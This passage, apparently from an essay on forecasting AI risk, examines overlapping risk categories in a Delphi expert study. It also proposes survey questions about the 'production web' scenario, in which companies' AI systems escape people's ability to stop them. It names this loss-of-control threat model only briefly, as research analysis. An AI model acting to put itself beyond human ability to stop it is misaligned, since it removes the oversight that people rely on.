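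The risk categories in the Delphi study overlap. Someone who expected a production web could record it under competitive dynamics, multi-agent risks, power centralization, unemployment, loss of agency or failed governance. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. If these risks were separate and independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent. But one disaster could count under several headings, and Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion.

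A survey could avoid much of this by describing the events of the production web itself and asking how likely they are, whether the respondent would call the companies' AI systems aligned, and when people would lose the ability to stop those systems. Christiano and Critch would probably still disagree about the word "aligned", but their answers to the first question would show whether they expect different futures.
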